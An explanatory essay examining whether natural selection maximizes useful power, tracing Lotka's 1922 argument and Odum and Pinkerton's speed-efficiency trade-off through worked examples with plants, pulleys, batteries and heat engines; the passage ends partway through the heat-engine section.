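# The maximum power principle: does natural selection favour systems that maximize useful energy flow?

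## Energy, power and arguments from selection

The maximum power principle holds that, under competition, the systems that maximize useful power within their constraints prevail. Useful power is, roughly, the rate at which a system turns energy into work, growth and offspring. The idea goes back to the mathematician and physical chemist Alfred Lotka, who argued in 1922 that competition for energy makes natural selection increase the flow of energy through living systems. The ecologist Howard T. Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton reworked it in 1955, adding that useful power is greatest at an intermediate efficiency.

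If selection did produce maximizers of this kind, we could predict something about how a forest uses sunlight just from knowing that it had come through a long competition, without knowing which trees grew there. Supporters such as Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, apply the principle to forests, streams and national economies. They also report Odum's view in the 1960s that the United States should stay in the race to use fossil fuels while these were abundant, because more frugal societies would lose out to those that burned more. If selection does not generally produce such maximizers, the principle is not a sound basis for forecasts and advice of this sort.

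### Energy, available energy and useful power

Under the first law of thermodynamics, energy is never created or destroyed but only changes form, so an ecologist can draw up an energy budget for an animal or a lake. The second law concerns the quality of energy. Nielsen, Müller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Thermodynamics in Ecology* that each transformation leaves energy less able to do work. Sunlight is high in quality, the chemical energy in sugar is intermediate, and heat is lowest because it does work only while flowing from a warmer place to a cooler one. A leaf at the same temperature as the surrounding air contains plenty of heat but cannot use it to do work.

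Available energy, which engineers call exergy, is the part of an energy flow that can do work. It is measured as the work a system could do in coming to equilibrium with its surroundings, so it depends on both the system and the surroundings. The distinction between energy and available energy matters for reading the older literature. Lotka thought and wrote in terms of available energy rather than energy as such, according to *What did Lotka really say?*, a reassessment of his 1922 papers.

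Power is the rate at which energy is transferred or converted. A stove that burns a sack of coal in a day releases the same energy as one that takes a week, but has seven times the power. The usual unit is the watt, which is one joule per second.

A plant can illustrate the remaining terms. Van Valen's *Energy and Evolution* begins with sunlight falling on a forest, where some is reflected and some turns to heat in tissues that don't photosynthesize. Suppose 1,000 joules of light reach a plant every second. (The figures are invented, and for simplicity all the light counts as available energy.) The plant reflects 200 joules or lets them pass through, and absorbs the other 800. Most of that becomes heat at once, and only 20 joules end up in newly made sugar. The plant then uses 8 joules in respiration, the process of breaking down sugar to keep itself alive. That leaves 12 joules a second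 for new leaves, roots and seeds.

Energy flux, or throughput, is the available energy that a system takes in and dissipates per unit of time. For this plant it is about 800 watts. Useful power is the rate at which the system turns energy into work or structure that helps it persist, grow or reproduce. For forests, Hall and McWhirter measure it as the sugar left after respiration (net photosynthesis). By that measure, the plant's useful power is 12 watts. Efficiency is useful output divided by energy taken in, which here is 12/800, or 1.5%. The result depends on where the boundary is drawn. The sugar-making step alone is 2.5% efficient, and 60% of the sugar remains after respiration, so an efficiency figure means little unless its input and output are specified.

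The word "useful" is also imprecise. Part of the 8 joules lost in respiration powers repair, which helps a plant persist, but net photosynthesis excludes that energy. Net photosynthesis is a reasonable, measurable convention, but it is narrower than the definition.

Two more hypothetical plants show why the choice of quantity matters. One grows on a hot, bright slope and the other in shade. The plant on the slope makes more sugar but also respires much more.

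| Plant | Light absorbed (watts) | Sugar made (watts) | Sugar respired (watts) | Sugar left: useful power (watts) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 800 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Hot slope | 900 | 24 | 14 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Shade | 200 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2.5% |

The plant on the hot slope has the greatest energy flux, the plant on open ground the greatest useful power, and the shaded plant the greatest efficiency. The claim that evolution "maximizes energy" could therefore mean several things, which favour different plants. Lotka framed his principle in terms of flux, and Odum in terms of useful power. A related claim, the maximum entropy production principle, holds that systems driven by an energy source settle where they dissipate available energy fastest, which would favour the plant on the hot slope. Hall and McWhirter think this last version misunderstands Darwinian competition.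 In their view, selection acts on the energy that an organism puts into survival and reproduction, and high dissipation is only incidental.

### What natural selection needs

The principle relies on natural selection, so the case for it depends in large part on where selection operates. The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in fitness, meaning how much each contributes to later generations. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the third condition is slightly too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring and height passes from parent to child, height will spread even if being tall brings no advantage a generation later.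 In Darwin's own example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, longer-legged wolves catch more prey, starve less often and leave long-legged cubs, so long legs spread through the population over many generations.

Lewontin deliberately left scarcity off this list. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total. Natural selection can therefore occur without competition for energy. An argument that selection raises energy use has to add to Lewontin's conditions either competition for energy or some other reason why variants that use more of it leave more descendants.

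Selection also depends on how quickly organisms reproduce. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, so every individual of either type has exactly two offspring. One type splits after one day because its metabolism is more efficient, and the other splits after two. The first multiplies by 2 each day and the second by the square root of 2, about 1.41. Starting with one of each, there are 1,024 of the faster type and 32 of the slower type after ten days. The rate of reproduction decides this outcome, and the faster type owes its advantage to its efficient metabolism. Power is also a rate, but the example doesn't require the faster type to take in more energy per individual than the slower type.

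Supporters also apply the principle to ecosystems, rivers and economies, which do not reproduce as wolves and bacteria do. A young wood on cleared ground may get its oaks from one older wood, its fungi from another and its beetles from a dozen more, so it has no particular parent to resemble. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) borrows Godfrey-Smith's phrase for this problem, "too many parents", and accepts that it keeps most communities of many species from meeting Lewontin's conditions. A river has no parents at all. Economies are a mixed case because Lewontin's conditions allow cultural inheritance. A farming method or a way of running a firm might spread by selection as people copy it, but a national economy as a whole leaves no descendants.

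Such systems can still differ in how long they last. *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) describes "selection by survival", which requires only persistence. Given a varied collection and enough time, the members that remain will be those with traits that help them remain. (Gaia is James Lovelock's hypothesis that life and the Earth together form a self-regulating system. Selection without reproduction is of interest here because there is only one such system.) Suppose a hundred ponds differ in how well they withstand drought. After a century of dry summers, twenty are left, and they are hardier on average than the original hundred. But if the ponds themselves do not change, none of the twenty is hardier than the hardiest pond at the start. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* raises the concern that without replication and new mutation, the existing variation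 can only shrink. In a breeding population, by contrast, the offspring of the best vary around their parents, some surpass them, and the next round of selection starts from there.

Ponds change as species arrive and silt builds up, and defenders of selection by survival use this in their argument. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* discusses Godfrey-Smith's verdict that selection without reproduction is only "a pale analogue" of Darwin's process. It contrasts this with the reply that individuals which acquire helpful changes outlast the others because of those changes, which is a selective explanation of why they are there. Doolittle would go further and add differential persistence to Lewontin's conditions, with a thing's resemblance to its earlier self taking the place of heredity. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) addresses the harder problem of explaining complex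 adaptation in systems that lack standard populations and reproduction.

Part of this dispute is over how the word "selection" may be used. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* makes the more substantive point that differential survival can filter a collection of systems but does not explain any tendency of a system to acquire the properties that keep it going. That requires a mechanism inside the system. A pond that improves by chance does not spread copies of itself. If streams or whole ecosystems do come to maximize power, the disappearance of the weaker ones is therefore at most part of the explanation. The rest has to come from physics, from selection among the organisms inside, or from people copying what works.

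### Selection arguments and "as if" maximization

The maximum power principle belongs to a family of selection arguments. In these arguments, variants differ in some quantity and depend on a resource that is too scarce for all of them. Those with less of the quantity get less of the resource and disappear, through death, failure to breed or displacement. After many rounds, the survivors therefore have a lot of the quantity and behave as if they were maximizing it. For the plants above, the quantity might be the sugar left over for new leaves, and the resource might be room to grow. Coherence arguments in decision theory have a similar outline. They hold that an agent can be led into sure losses if its choices are not consistent with maximizing a single utility function.

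Each step can fail. The quantity must cause the success, not merely accompany it. Selection must eliminate inferior variants faster than new ones arise, and conditions must stay stable long enough for it to do so. Even then, the survivors are only the best of the variants that arose. A plant that captured ten times as much light with no added disadvantage would presumably outcompete the others, but selection could not favour it if it never arose. The definition of the principle allows for this with the phrase "within their constraints", so it matters which constraints each application of the principle includes.

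Selection does not always produce a single winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes populations with two types, each of which spreads when it is the rarer. Selection brings the mixture to an intermediate point and keeps it there, so neither type eliminates the other. A selection argument that ranks variants on one fixed scale does not fit such a population, because each type's advantage depends on how common it is.

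"As if" does not imply purpose. A plant does not intend to maximize sugar, and no one set it that task. The claim is that an observer could predict the plant's form and behaviour by working out which of the available designs yields the most sugar, because designs that yielded less have disappeared. Similarly, in Darwin's comparison of nature with a breeder, nature "selects" without an actual breeder or a plan. *The Entropy of Entropy* distinguishes a final goal in nature from a mere direction, in which some property of a system tends toward an extreme value. A marble in a bowl ends up at the lowest point, and one can call this minimizing height without implying that the marble wants to be low. The principle needs only a direction of that kind, but the direction must be real. A system that has high power for reasons unconnected with how it came to survive is not evidence of maximization.

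It is also unclear whether the plant, the species or the forest is supposed to do the maximizing. Hall and McWhirter concede that Lotka and Odum were both rather ambiguous about the level at which the mechanism operates, and say that modern science usually explains it as the collective effect of selection among individuals. This explanation doesn't establish whether the collective effect maximizes anything.

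Odum and his followers hold that the systems that survive competition are those that maximize useful power. A rival school argues that systems last because they keep slack, meaning capacity, reserves or alternative pathways not used for present output. Others start from Lewontin's remark that the individual is the primary focus of natural selection, and argue that selection among individuals need not maximize any property of the whole system.

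## Lotka's argument that competition raises energy flow

Lotka made his case in two short papers published consecutively in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 1922. The first, *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, contains the derivation. In the second, *Natural Selection as a Physical Principle*, he proposed that selection can settle questions that the laws of thermodynamics leave open. *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics* (2025) says he is generally acknowledged as the intellectual father of the attempt to join thermodynamics to the theory of evolution.

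Lotka started from a remark the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann made in 1886 about what animals struggle over. In the passage that Hall and McWhirter quote, Boltzmann thought the struggle was for the low entropy that becomes available as energy passes from the hot sun to the cold earth. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has lost its capacity to do work. He ruled out raw materials, because air, water and soil are abundant, and energy as such, because every body holds plenty of it as heat. Lotka restated Boltzmann's idea as a struggle for available energy.

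### The argument in steps

The derivation uses no equations and runs as follows.

1. Organisms compete for available energy.
2. The advantage goes to the organisms that are best at capturing available energy and directing it into uses that preserve the species. They increase in number or mass. At this stage the energy takes a new path through living things, but the total need not change.
3. Suppose the sun or some other source supplies more available energy than all living things together are tapping. An organism that can tap the surplus is able to grow without taking anything from the others. Selection preserves and multiplies it, and the total energy flux rises.
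4. Suppose there is also unused matter that organisms could build into their bodies. Those able to use it will spread, and the total mass of living things will grow. Energy flux will grow too, because, other things being equal, it is proportional to mass.
5. Where the supply of matter is fixed, energy flux can still rise if the same matter passes through the cycle of growth, death and regrowth more quickly.
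6. As long as unused matter and unused energy remain, natural selection therefore increases the total mass of living things, the circulation of matter and the energy flux. Lotka summed this up as a tendency of selection to maximize energy flux "so far as compatible with the constraints to which the system is subject".
7. If organisms vary enough for suitable types to turn up sooner or later, evolution as a whole moves in the same direction.

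The advantage in step 2 belongs to a species, while the energy flux in step 6 is that of living nature as a whole. Step 2 also concerns only the energy that organisms put to good use, which is close to useful power, whereas step 6 concerns all the available energy that passes through. The plant on the hot slope in the earlier example had more energy flux than the plant on open ground but less sugar left for growth, so under step 2 the plant on open ground would be favoured. Lotka's conclusion follows only if the organisms that put more energy to use also raise the total flux. That assumption is safe when a newcomer taps an untouched source, because everything it takes in is additional, but less safe when the newcomer replaces something else.

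Step 2 also assumes that energy is what organisms most need. Hall argues, and Hall and McWhirter repeat, that energy is a general resource. An organism can divert it to whatever difficulty it faces, and the more it accumulates, the more offspring it can produce. This is plausible for an animal that could use spare energy to search for water or fight off a rival, but less so for a plant that has run out of phosphorus and may be unable to turn extra sugar into seeds. Lotka was more careful here than Boltzmann, because he did not assume that materials are always abundant and included unused matter in his conditions wherever growth would require it.

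Steps 4 and 5 describe two ways of raising energy flux. If *M* is the mass of living matter and *r* is the energy that passes through each kilogram of it per year, the energy flux is *M* × *r*. In Lotka's image of a wheel, a larger *M* enlarges the wheel and a larger *r* makes it spin faster.

Lotka illustrated the second way with American farming. The United States then produced about 1.37 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories of food a year. At 4,270 kilocalories per adult per day, this was enough for about 105 million people, whom he counted as equivalent to 88 million adults. If farmers doubled the rate at which crops grew and harvested two crops a year instead of one, the fields would hold no more plant matter on average, but they would feed twice as many people. If the population grew to match, the energy flux through people and the organisms that feed them would double.

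The example shows that energy flux can rise without more matter in the fields. It illustrates selection less well, because farmers plan their harvests. A wild species that speeds up the return of nutrients to the soil may help its rivals as much as itself, and Lotka did not explain why selection would favour it in that case.

### When the unused energy runs out

Lotka's argument depends on the unused surplus. Suppose 100 units of available energy reach a valley each day, and the established plants use 60, leaving 40 unused. A new species then arrives.

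| Situation | Established plants | Newcomer | Unused | Total energy flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the newcomer arrives | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Newcomer only displaces established plants | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Newcomer taps only the unused energy | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Newcomer later takes 10 units from the others | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

If the newcomer only displaces other plants, it succeeds but the total stays at 60, which Lotka called a mere diversion of the energy flux. Lotka's argument depends on the other case, in which the newcomer taps the unused 40 units, succeeds just as well, and raises the total to 100.

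Once no energy is left unused, competition can remain as fierce as before, but one competitor can gain only what another loses. The newcomer can go from 40 units to 50 only if the established plants fall from 60 to 50. Selection may still favour the newcomer, but the argument gives no reason to expect a higher total. The total could even fall if a species gained ground by poisoning the soil for its neighbours, and some of the light they had captured then fell on bare earth.

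Also, showing that energy flow rises while there is room does not show that it reaches its maximum. Suppose the newcomer can reach only 25 of the 40 unused units, because the other 15 fall on rock, where a plant would use more energy staying alive than it could collect. The total settles at 85, although some available energy is still unused. A defender of the principle can say that 85 is the most the constraints allow, but those constraints now include the energy a plant needs to survive on rock as well as the supply of sunlight.

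At the end of the paper, Lotka wrote that the significance of this clause had still to be established, and he described the whole paper as preliminary. Unless someone lists the constraints in advance, almost any energy flux can pass for the greatest possible, which makes the principle hard to test.

### What selection has to choose from

Lotka did not think that evolution automatically moves in the direction selection favours. He distinguished "generating influences", which produce new types of organism, from "selecting influences", which pick among them. A simple chemical reaction can give only a limited number of products, so selection among them has little scope. But he saw no reason to suppose that the number of possible types of organism was finite. He admitted that nobody knew much about what generates them, and concluded only that suitable types would probably occur sooner or later.

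This is the weakest step in the derivation, because even infinite variety need not include a particular trait. A family of plants might vary endlessly in leaf shape without ever producing a member that can live on bare rock. "Sooner or later" also sets no time limit, so a living world that falls well short of the maximum today is not evidence against the claim.

Lotka nevertheless thought that humans were probably fulfilling, unconsciously, a law of nature under which power tends toward a maximum. He had raised the possibility of such a law in an earlier publication, where he observed that humans, as the most successful species, seemed to have sped up the circulation of matter through living things. He had not then identified the maximized quantity as power.

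The total energy flux of life has increased over its history, which is consistent with Lotka's argument, but *Natural reward as the fundamental macroevolutionary force* (2019) offers another explanation. As organisms became larger and more complex, those higher in the food chain could draw on the energy stored in all the living matter below them. Energy flux would then have risen as a by-product, not because high-energy forms outcompeted low-energy ones. The paper supports this explanation by arguing that direct struggles between groups of species were probably minor over the whole history of life, though they may have occasionally added to the increase, as when continents merged and their species met.

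The objection is strong against the popular version of Lotka's argument, in which species with high energy flux defeat species with low energy flux in direct contests. It is weaker against step 3, in which the newcomer succeeds by using energy that others have left. The first animals to eat plants would fit step 3 quite well. But both explanations predict a rise, so the rise alone cannot show that Lotka was right about the cause.

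### A law beside the first two laws

Lotka wanted to found a physical biology that would apply the methods of physics to living things. In his second 1922 paper, he pointed out that the two fundamental laws of thermodynamics rule out some events in a physical system but do not determine which of the remaining ones will occur.

A stack of firewood, for example, can burn in an hour, rot over ten years or lie in a dry shed for a century. All three outcomes conserve energy and are consistent with the second law. The laws rule out the ash and smoke turning back into wood by themselves, but they do not determine whether the wood will burn or how quickly. If fungi that can digest wood are competing for it, the theory of selection, rather than thermodynamics, gives us a reason to expect that some of them will reach it before long. Lotka therefore thought that selection could work as a further physical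 principle alongside the first two laws.

*A null model for testing thermodynamic optimization in ecological systems* (2011) reports that Lotka expected the principle to hold for ecological systems at every level because he considered it a physical law, not a biological one. The quantity in the principle is physical, since power has the same meaning for a fungus and a steam engine. But the reason to expect power to increase is selection, which, unlike gravity, does not operate everywhere. Calling the principle physical therefore doesn't justify applying it to systems in which selection is weak or absent.

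Some modern readers make a stronger claim than Lotka did. In *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, Bettencourt argues that because every organism needs available energy to live, organisms that harvest more of it than others will do better, in the sense of sustaining more of their kind and more mass. He reads Lotka as equating evolutionary fitness with the ability to obtain energy from the environment, and concludes that the idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics".

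The laws of physics support his first premise, since an organism cut off from every source of available energy will die, but they do not support the second, because an organism that harvests more energy may also use more, as the plant on the hot slope did. If two organisms differ only in that one gets more food, that one will presumably do better, but this conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that nothing else differs. Lotka's first principle was about directing energy into preserving the species, and intake is only part of that.

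Lotka based his argument on competition between organisms rather than on physics alone, although a similar physical principle was available. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had proposed that, of all possible energy transformations, the one that takes place is the one that transforms the most energy in a given time. Lotka replied that the resemblance to his own conclusion was only outward, that Ostwald's principle was not generally applicable, and that nothing seemed to warrant applying it to living systems.

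Enrico Sciubba's reassessment, *What did Lotka really say?*, attributes a narrower claim to Lotka. Sciubba insists that Lotka meant available energy throughout and stresses that the claim was always subject to constraints. He proposes calling it the "maximum exergy rate principle". He agrees that Lotka thought it worthy of a place beside the laws of thermodynamics. But he finds that it can be recast as a principle of maximum entropy production, or as the physical chemist Ilya Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy generation, only under different and rather strict additional conditions. According to Hall and McWhirter, Sciubba also thinks the clause about constraints fits the modern picture of evolution, in which organisms take whatever opportunities their surroundings offer.

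Not everyone accepts that Lotka was thinking in these terms. The review *The Entropy of Entropy* describes his papers as taking a "first-law stance", tracking amounts of energy and tending to ignore dissipation. The farming example gives this some support, since it counts only food calories. But Lotka wrote of available energy from the opening sentence, and his definition of energy flux, which Hall and McWhirter quote, explicitly includes dissipation. Sciubba's reading is therefore stronger. His emphasis on constraints also fits the text better than Bettencourt's certainty, because Lotka called the principle probable and said that its main qualification was still unclear.

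### Scarcity and abundance

After finishing the first paper, Lotka received a copy of *The Mechanism of Life* by James Johnstone, who had reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that living processes slow the increase of entropy. Johnstone was thinking mainly of plants. Sunlight that falls on bare ground turns to heat almost at once, whereas a plant stores some of that energy as sugar and wood. He argued that selection pushes animals in the same direction because it eliminates wasteful activity.

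Lotka answered in an addendum. In a world that contained only plants, he wrote, the arrival of animals would at first speed up dissipation, since animals burn what plants have stored. Even if animals later became less wasteful, they would still dissipate energy compared with plants. Johnstone needed to show that plants and animals together had evolved toward less dissipation, but he had shown this at most for the animals.

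In the addendum, Lotka also drew a distinction that became important to later writers. When the supply of available energy is limited, he wrote, the advantage goes to the organism that uses what it captures most economically. When the supply can expand, economy still helps, but it is only one way to succeed. Sooner or later two equally economical groups will compete, and the one better at tapping unused sources will win.

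Suppose two species share a fixed supply of 100 units of energy equally. One turns 10% of its energy into offspring and the other 12%, so they produce 5 and 6 units of offspring. The more efficient species gains ground, and the total energy flux stays at 100. Now suppose both species turn 10% into offspring, but one can reach another 20 units that the other cannot. It takes in 70 units and produces 7 units of offspring, while the other species still produces 5. The species with the extra energy also gains ground, but the total flux rises to 120.

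Hall and McWhirter summarize the second case by saying that, where energy is abundant, the advantage goes to the organism that maximizes the system's dissipative energy flux. Lotka's claim was weaker. The successful organism in his argument is no more wasteful than its rival. It succeeds because it can reach energy that its rival cannot, and the higher energy flux results from that success.

On this account, the trait that selection favours depends on how much energy is still unused, which can change as life spreads. Lotka believed that a large surplus remained in his day and that using energy economically would not become fully important until organisms had tapped much more of it. He later became more hesitant about the principle. Plants and thrifty animals work against the general increase in dissipation, and he found it difficult to see how any general principle could determine the point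 of balance. He also recalled the "principle of maximum work" in chemistry, which held that reactions proceed in the direction that releases the most heat. Chemists had to abandon it as a general law because some reactions that absorb heat occur spontaneously.

In Lotka's first case, where energy is scarce, the rivals differ only in how economically they use it. In his second, where energy is abundant, they differ only in how much of it they can reach. His addendum does not cover organisms that can capture energy faster only by using it less economically.

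## Odum and Pinkerton's trade-off between speed and efficiency

Odum wanted to know why photosynthesis is so inefficient. A leaf turns at most a few per cent of the sunlight it receives into sugar, although plants have competed for light for hundreds of millions of years. If higher efficiency always helped a plant, selection should have produced more of it.

In their 1955 paper "Time's speed regulator", Odum and Pinkerton argued that efficient processes are slow, and that an organism that handles energy slowly leaves it for its competitors. They therefore proposed that natural systems "tend to operate at that efficiency which produces a maximum power output" (quoted in Schymanski and Westhoff, 2020, *A blueprint for thermodynamically consistent box models*). Their proposal covers the case that Lotka left out, in which organisms can gain speed only by becoming less efficient.

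Like Lotka, Odum and Pinkerton wanted to fill a gap in thermodynamics, in their case the lack of a general rule for how fast entropy increases. Chapman, Childers and Vallino (2016), in *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology*, credit the 1955 paper with extending Lotka's idea from organisms to whole ecosystems. They say it did this by using Lars Onsager's 1931 theory of systems out of equilibrium. The theory assumes that each flow is proportional to the forces that drive it, which is a good approximation when the forces are small. Odum and Pinkerton's best-known number depends on this assumption.

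### The pulley

Doing work at a finite speed wastes energy. Physics Today (1984) illustrated this with falling water that turns a paddle wheel to lift a weight. The machine could turn all the available energy into work only if it had unlimited time. To lift the weight in a limited time, the water has to push harder than the weight pulls back, and the energy behind the extra push becomes heat.

Odum and Pinkerton began with Atwood's machine, then common in physics teaching, which is a rope over a pulley with a basket at each end. Hall and McWhirter describe a version in which rocks going down pull coal up from a mine. If the basket holds little coal, it rises quickly, but most of the rocks' energy turns to heat when their basket hits the ground. If the coal weighs almost as much as the rocks, each trip delivers a lot of coal but takes a very long time.

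Let *M* be the mass of the rocks and *m* the mass of the coal. One trip through a height *h* uses *Mgh* of energy, where *g* is the strength of gravity, and stores *mgh* in the raised coal. The efficiency is therefore *m*/*M*. Suppose the baskets move at a steady speed proportional to the difference in weight, as they roughly would in thick oil. Useful power is the weight of the coal multiplied by its speed, so it varies as *m*(*M* − *m*). This is zero when the coal basket is empty and when the two sides balance. It peaks at *m* = *M*/2, where the efficiency is 50%.

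The table gives three loads for 10 kg of rocks, in units chosen to keep the numbers simple.

| Coal (kg) | Speed | Energy used per second | Useful power | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The 2 kg and 8 kg loads give the same useful power, but the lighter load uses four times as much energy. Energy use is greatest, at 100 units, when the basket is empty and the machine does no useful work. The machine's energy flux (Lotka's quantity) and useful power (Odum's) therefore peak at different loads, so an organism that resembled it could not maximize both.

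Odum and Pinkerton drew similar conclusions about ecological, biochemical, electrical and economic processes, and Odum later extended the principle to hurricanes and stars. Hall gives the example of a cyclist, who accelerates best in the middle of a gear's range rather than at its slow, efficient end. The paper's breadth is a strength. In any system where a force has to push a flow through a resistance, a bigger load leaves less force to keep the flow moving.

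### A private store and a shared one

The same arithmetic applies to a battery. Suppose it supplies 10 volts and has an internal resistance of 1 ohm. A load of *R* ohms then draws a current of 10/(1 + *R*) amperes. Some of the battery's energy becomes heat inside it, and the rest reaches the load. The last two columns assume that the battery holds 1,000 joules and keeps its voltage until it is empty.

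| Load (ohms) | Power drawn (watts) | Useful power (watts) | Efficiency | Time to empty (seconds) | Total useful work (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 20 | 500 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 80% | 50 | 800 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 100 | 900 |

Useful power peaks when the load equals the internal resistance, which engineers call impedance matching. But the matched 1-ohm load gets only 500 joules of work out of the battery, while the 4-ohm load gets 800. An organism with a safe store of food and no deadline would do better to run slowly.

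This changes when two devices compete for the same energy. Suppose both draw on a store of 1,000 joules, each through its own 1-ohm resistance, and one has a 1-ohm load while the other has a 4-ohm load. Together they draw 70 watts, so the store lasts about 14 seconds. In that time the fast device, with the 1-ohm load, does 357 joules of work and the slow one does 229. The slow device wastes a smaller share of the energy it draws, but it does less work because it draws much less.

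This is the best case for Odum and Pinkerton's view. The fast device does less than the 400 joules of work that each device would have done if both had been slow, but it still beats its rival, and selection works on relative success. Speed helps here because the devices share a store, so a rival can take whatever a slower device leaves behind. If each device had its own store, the 4-ohm load would win.

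### Feeding energy back

Odum later added a mechanism. In a passage that Hall and McWhirter quote, he wrote that systems, as they organize themselves, "reinforce (choose) pathways with the optimum load" and so reach the efficiency that gives the greatest output. A pathway is a route that energy takes through the system, such as from sunlight to grass to cattle. It reinforces itself when part of its output goes back into capturing more energy, for example when a tree turns sugar into leaves.

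Suppose each battery device uses its useful work to build copies of itself, each copy takes 1,000 joules to build, and every copy comes with a battery that never runs down. The 1-ohm device needs 40 seconds to make a copy and the 4-ohm device needs 62.5. If there is one of each at the start, the 1-ohm type doubles 25 times in 1,000 seconds and the 4-ohm type 16 times, so the 1-ohm devices end up outnumbering the others by 512 to 1. A 56% advantage in power leads to this ratio because each copy makes further copies.

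Odum also used feedback to explain why releasing energy faster is not enough. He argued in 1970 that energy which turns to heat too quickly cannot go back into the system to do useful work there. This was his answer to geologists' finding that meandering streams and branching river networks release the energy of falling water more slowly than straight channels would, which seems to count against any rule of maximum energy flow. On his account, the extra dissipation of a straight channel would bring it no advantage.

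Feedback matters most for systems that leave no offspring, such as forests and streams, because the principle needs an internal mechanism to apply to them, and Odum's reinforced pathways could be that mechanism. Lotka had described a possible example, in which animals eat plants but also fertilize the soil, so the plants capture more light and can feed more animals.

But feedback strengthens whatever returns a benefit to its source, which may not raise the power of the whole system. A herd benefits from its manure if it grazes the same ground later, but not if a river carries the nutrients to another valley, even though the plants there may grow just as well. A parasite also turns captured energy into more parasites, and it can weaken its host in the process. The doubling example avoids these problems because each device keeps all of its own output.

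### How general is 50%?

In a passage that Schymanski and Westhoff quote, Odum and Pinkerton claimed that a system running at maximum power can be at most half as efficient as a reversible process, meaning one slow enough to waste nothing. This claim is too strong, because the pulley is a counterexample.

The calculation above assumed a speed proportional to the difference in weight. Something like the drag of thick oil has to hold the baskets to that speed. In Hall and McWhirter's account, however, friction is negligible, and without friction the baskets accelerate all the way. Their acceleration is *g*(*M* − *m*)/(*M* + *m*), and the time they take from rest varies as one over its square root. Average useful power over a fixed drop therefore varies as

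*m* × √[(*M* − *m*)/(*M* + *m*)].

If *x* is the efficiency *m*/*M*, power peaks when *x*² + *x* = 1, so *x* ≈ 0.62. The best load is now 62% of the weight of the rocks instead of half.

| Efficiency | Power at steady speed (% of peak) | Average power when accelerating (% of peak) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 54 |
| 50% | 100 | 96 |
| 62% | 94 | 100 |
| 80% | 64 | 89 |

The accelerating machine loses only 11% of its peak power when it runs at 80% efficiency. If an organism's trade-off were this flat, selection for power alone would favour the peak only weakly. Even a small separate advantage in saving energy could then raise the best efficiency well above 62%.

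In *The theory of power and efficiency in ecology*, Silvert (1982) rejected the standard analysis of Atwood's machine as invalid and concluded that the best efficiency depends on the individual system. For aquatic animals that forage optimally, Silvert calculated an efficiency below 50% when water flows smoothly past the body and as high as 67% when the flow is turbulent.

A pulley can reach the same upper figure. Turbulent drag grows with the square of speed, so the speed of the baskets grows only with the square root of the difference in weight. In general, if speed varies as that difference raised to a power *p*, useful power peaks at an efficiency of 1/(1 + *p*). This gives one half for thick oil (*p* = 1), two thirds for turbulent drag (*p* = ½), and one third for a flow that increases with the square of the difference (*p* = 2). So the 50% figure comes from a linear relation between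 force and flow, which Onsager's theory assumes.

In a 1983 reply, quoted in Hall and McWhirter's slides on energy and evolution, Odum denied that he and Pinkerton had used mechanical analogies to draw conclusions about living things. He said they had started from a general account of energy, of which machines and organisms were both special cases, "each with special aspects". This is a fair answer to the charge of arguing by analogy, but it doesn't justify their figure for efficiency at maximum power, because the special aspects determine where the peak lies. *Maximum Power And Maximum Entropy Production* accepts this and treats the best combination of load and rate as something to measure for each system.

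Simulations of competing pulleys have also converged on different efficiencies. In *02 OamLab V1.10*, Boyle (2017) linked Atwood machines into chains that compete for a scarce resource, split in two and mutate. The machines converged on an efficiency of about 62%, the figure for accelerating weights. In a companion model, *03 MppLab V1.09*, Boyle (2017) arranged the machines in webs, and they converged on about 50%. Both models support the idea that competition can drive a population to a power peak. But the first model defined fitness by both the time taken to reproduce and the efficiency of energy use, so it built in a reward for power and did not test whether nature rewards organisms in the same way.

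### Heat engines

Physicists arrived at a similar trade-off in engines that run on heat. The greatest possible efficiency of such an engine is the Carnot efficiency, 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h and *T*c are the absolute temperatures of the heat source and of the surroundings that take up the waste heat. An engine reaches it only by running infinitely slowly, and its power is then zero. Curzon and Ahlborn (1975), in *Efficiency of a Carnot engine at maximum power output*, asked what happens when heat takes time to flow into and out of the engine. They found that the efficiency at maximum power is

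1 − √(*T*c/*T*h).

A simplified engine shows where the square root comes from. Let heat enter the working gas at a rate proportional to the difference between the source temperature and the gas temperature *T*w, and let everything else run perfectly. A cooler gas draws in heat faster but converts less of it into work. Useful power varies as

(*T*h − *T*w) × (1 − *T*c/*T*w),

and it peaks when *T*w = √(*T*h*T*c).

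Take a source at 900 kelvin and surroundings at 400 kelvin, with 1 watt of heat flowing in for each kelvin of difference.

| Gas temperature (kelvin) | Heat taken in (watts) | Efficiency | Useful power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| 600 | 300 | 33% | 100 |
| 720 | 180 | 44% | 80 |
| 900 | 0 | 56% (Carnot) | 0 |

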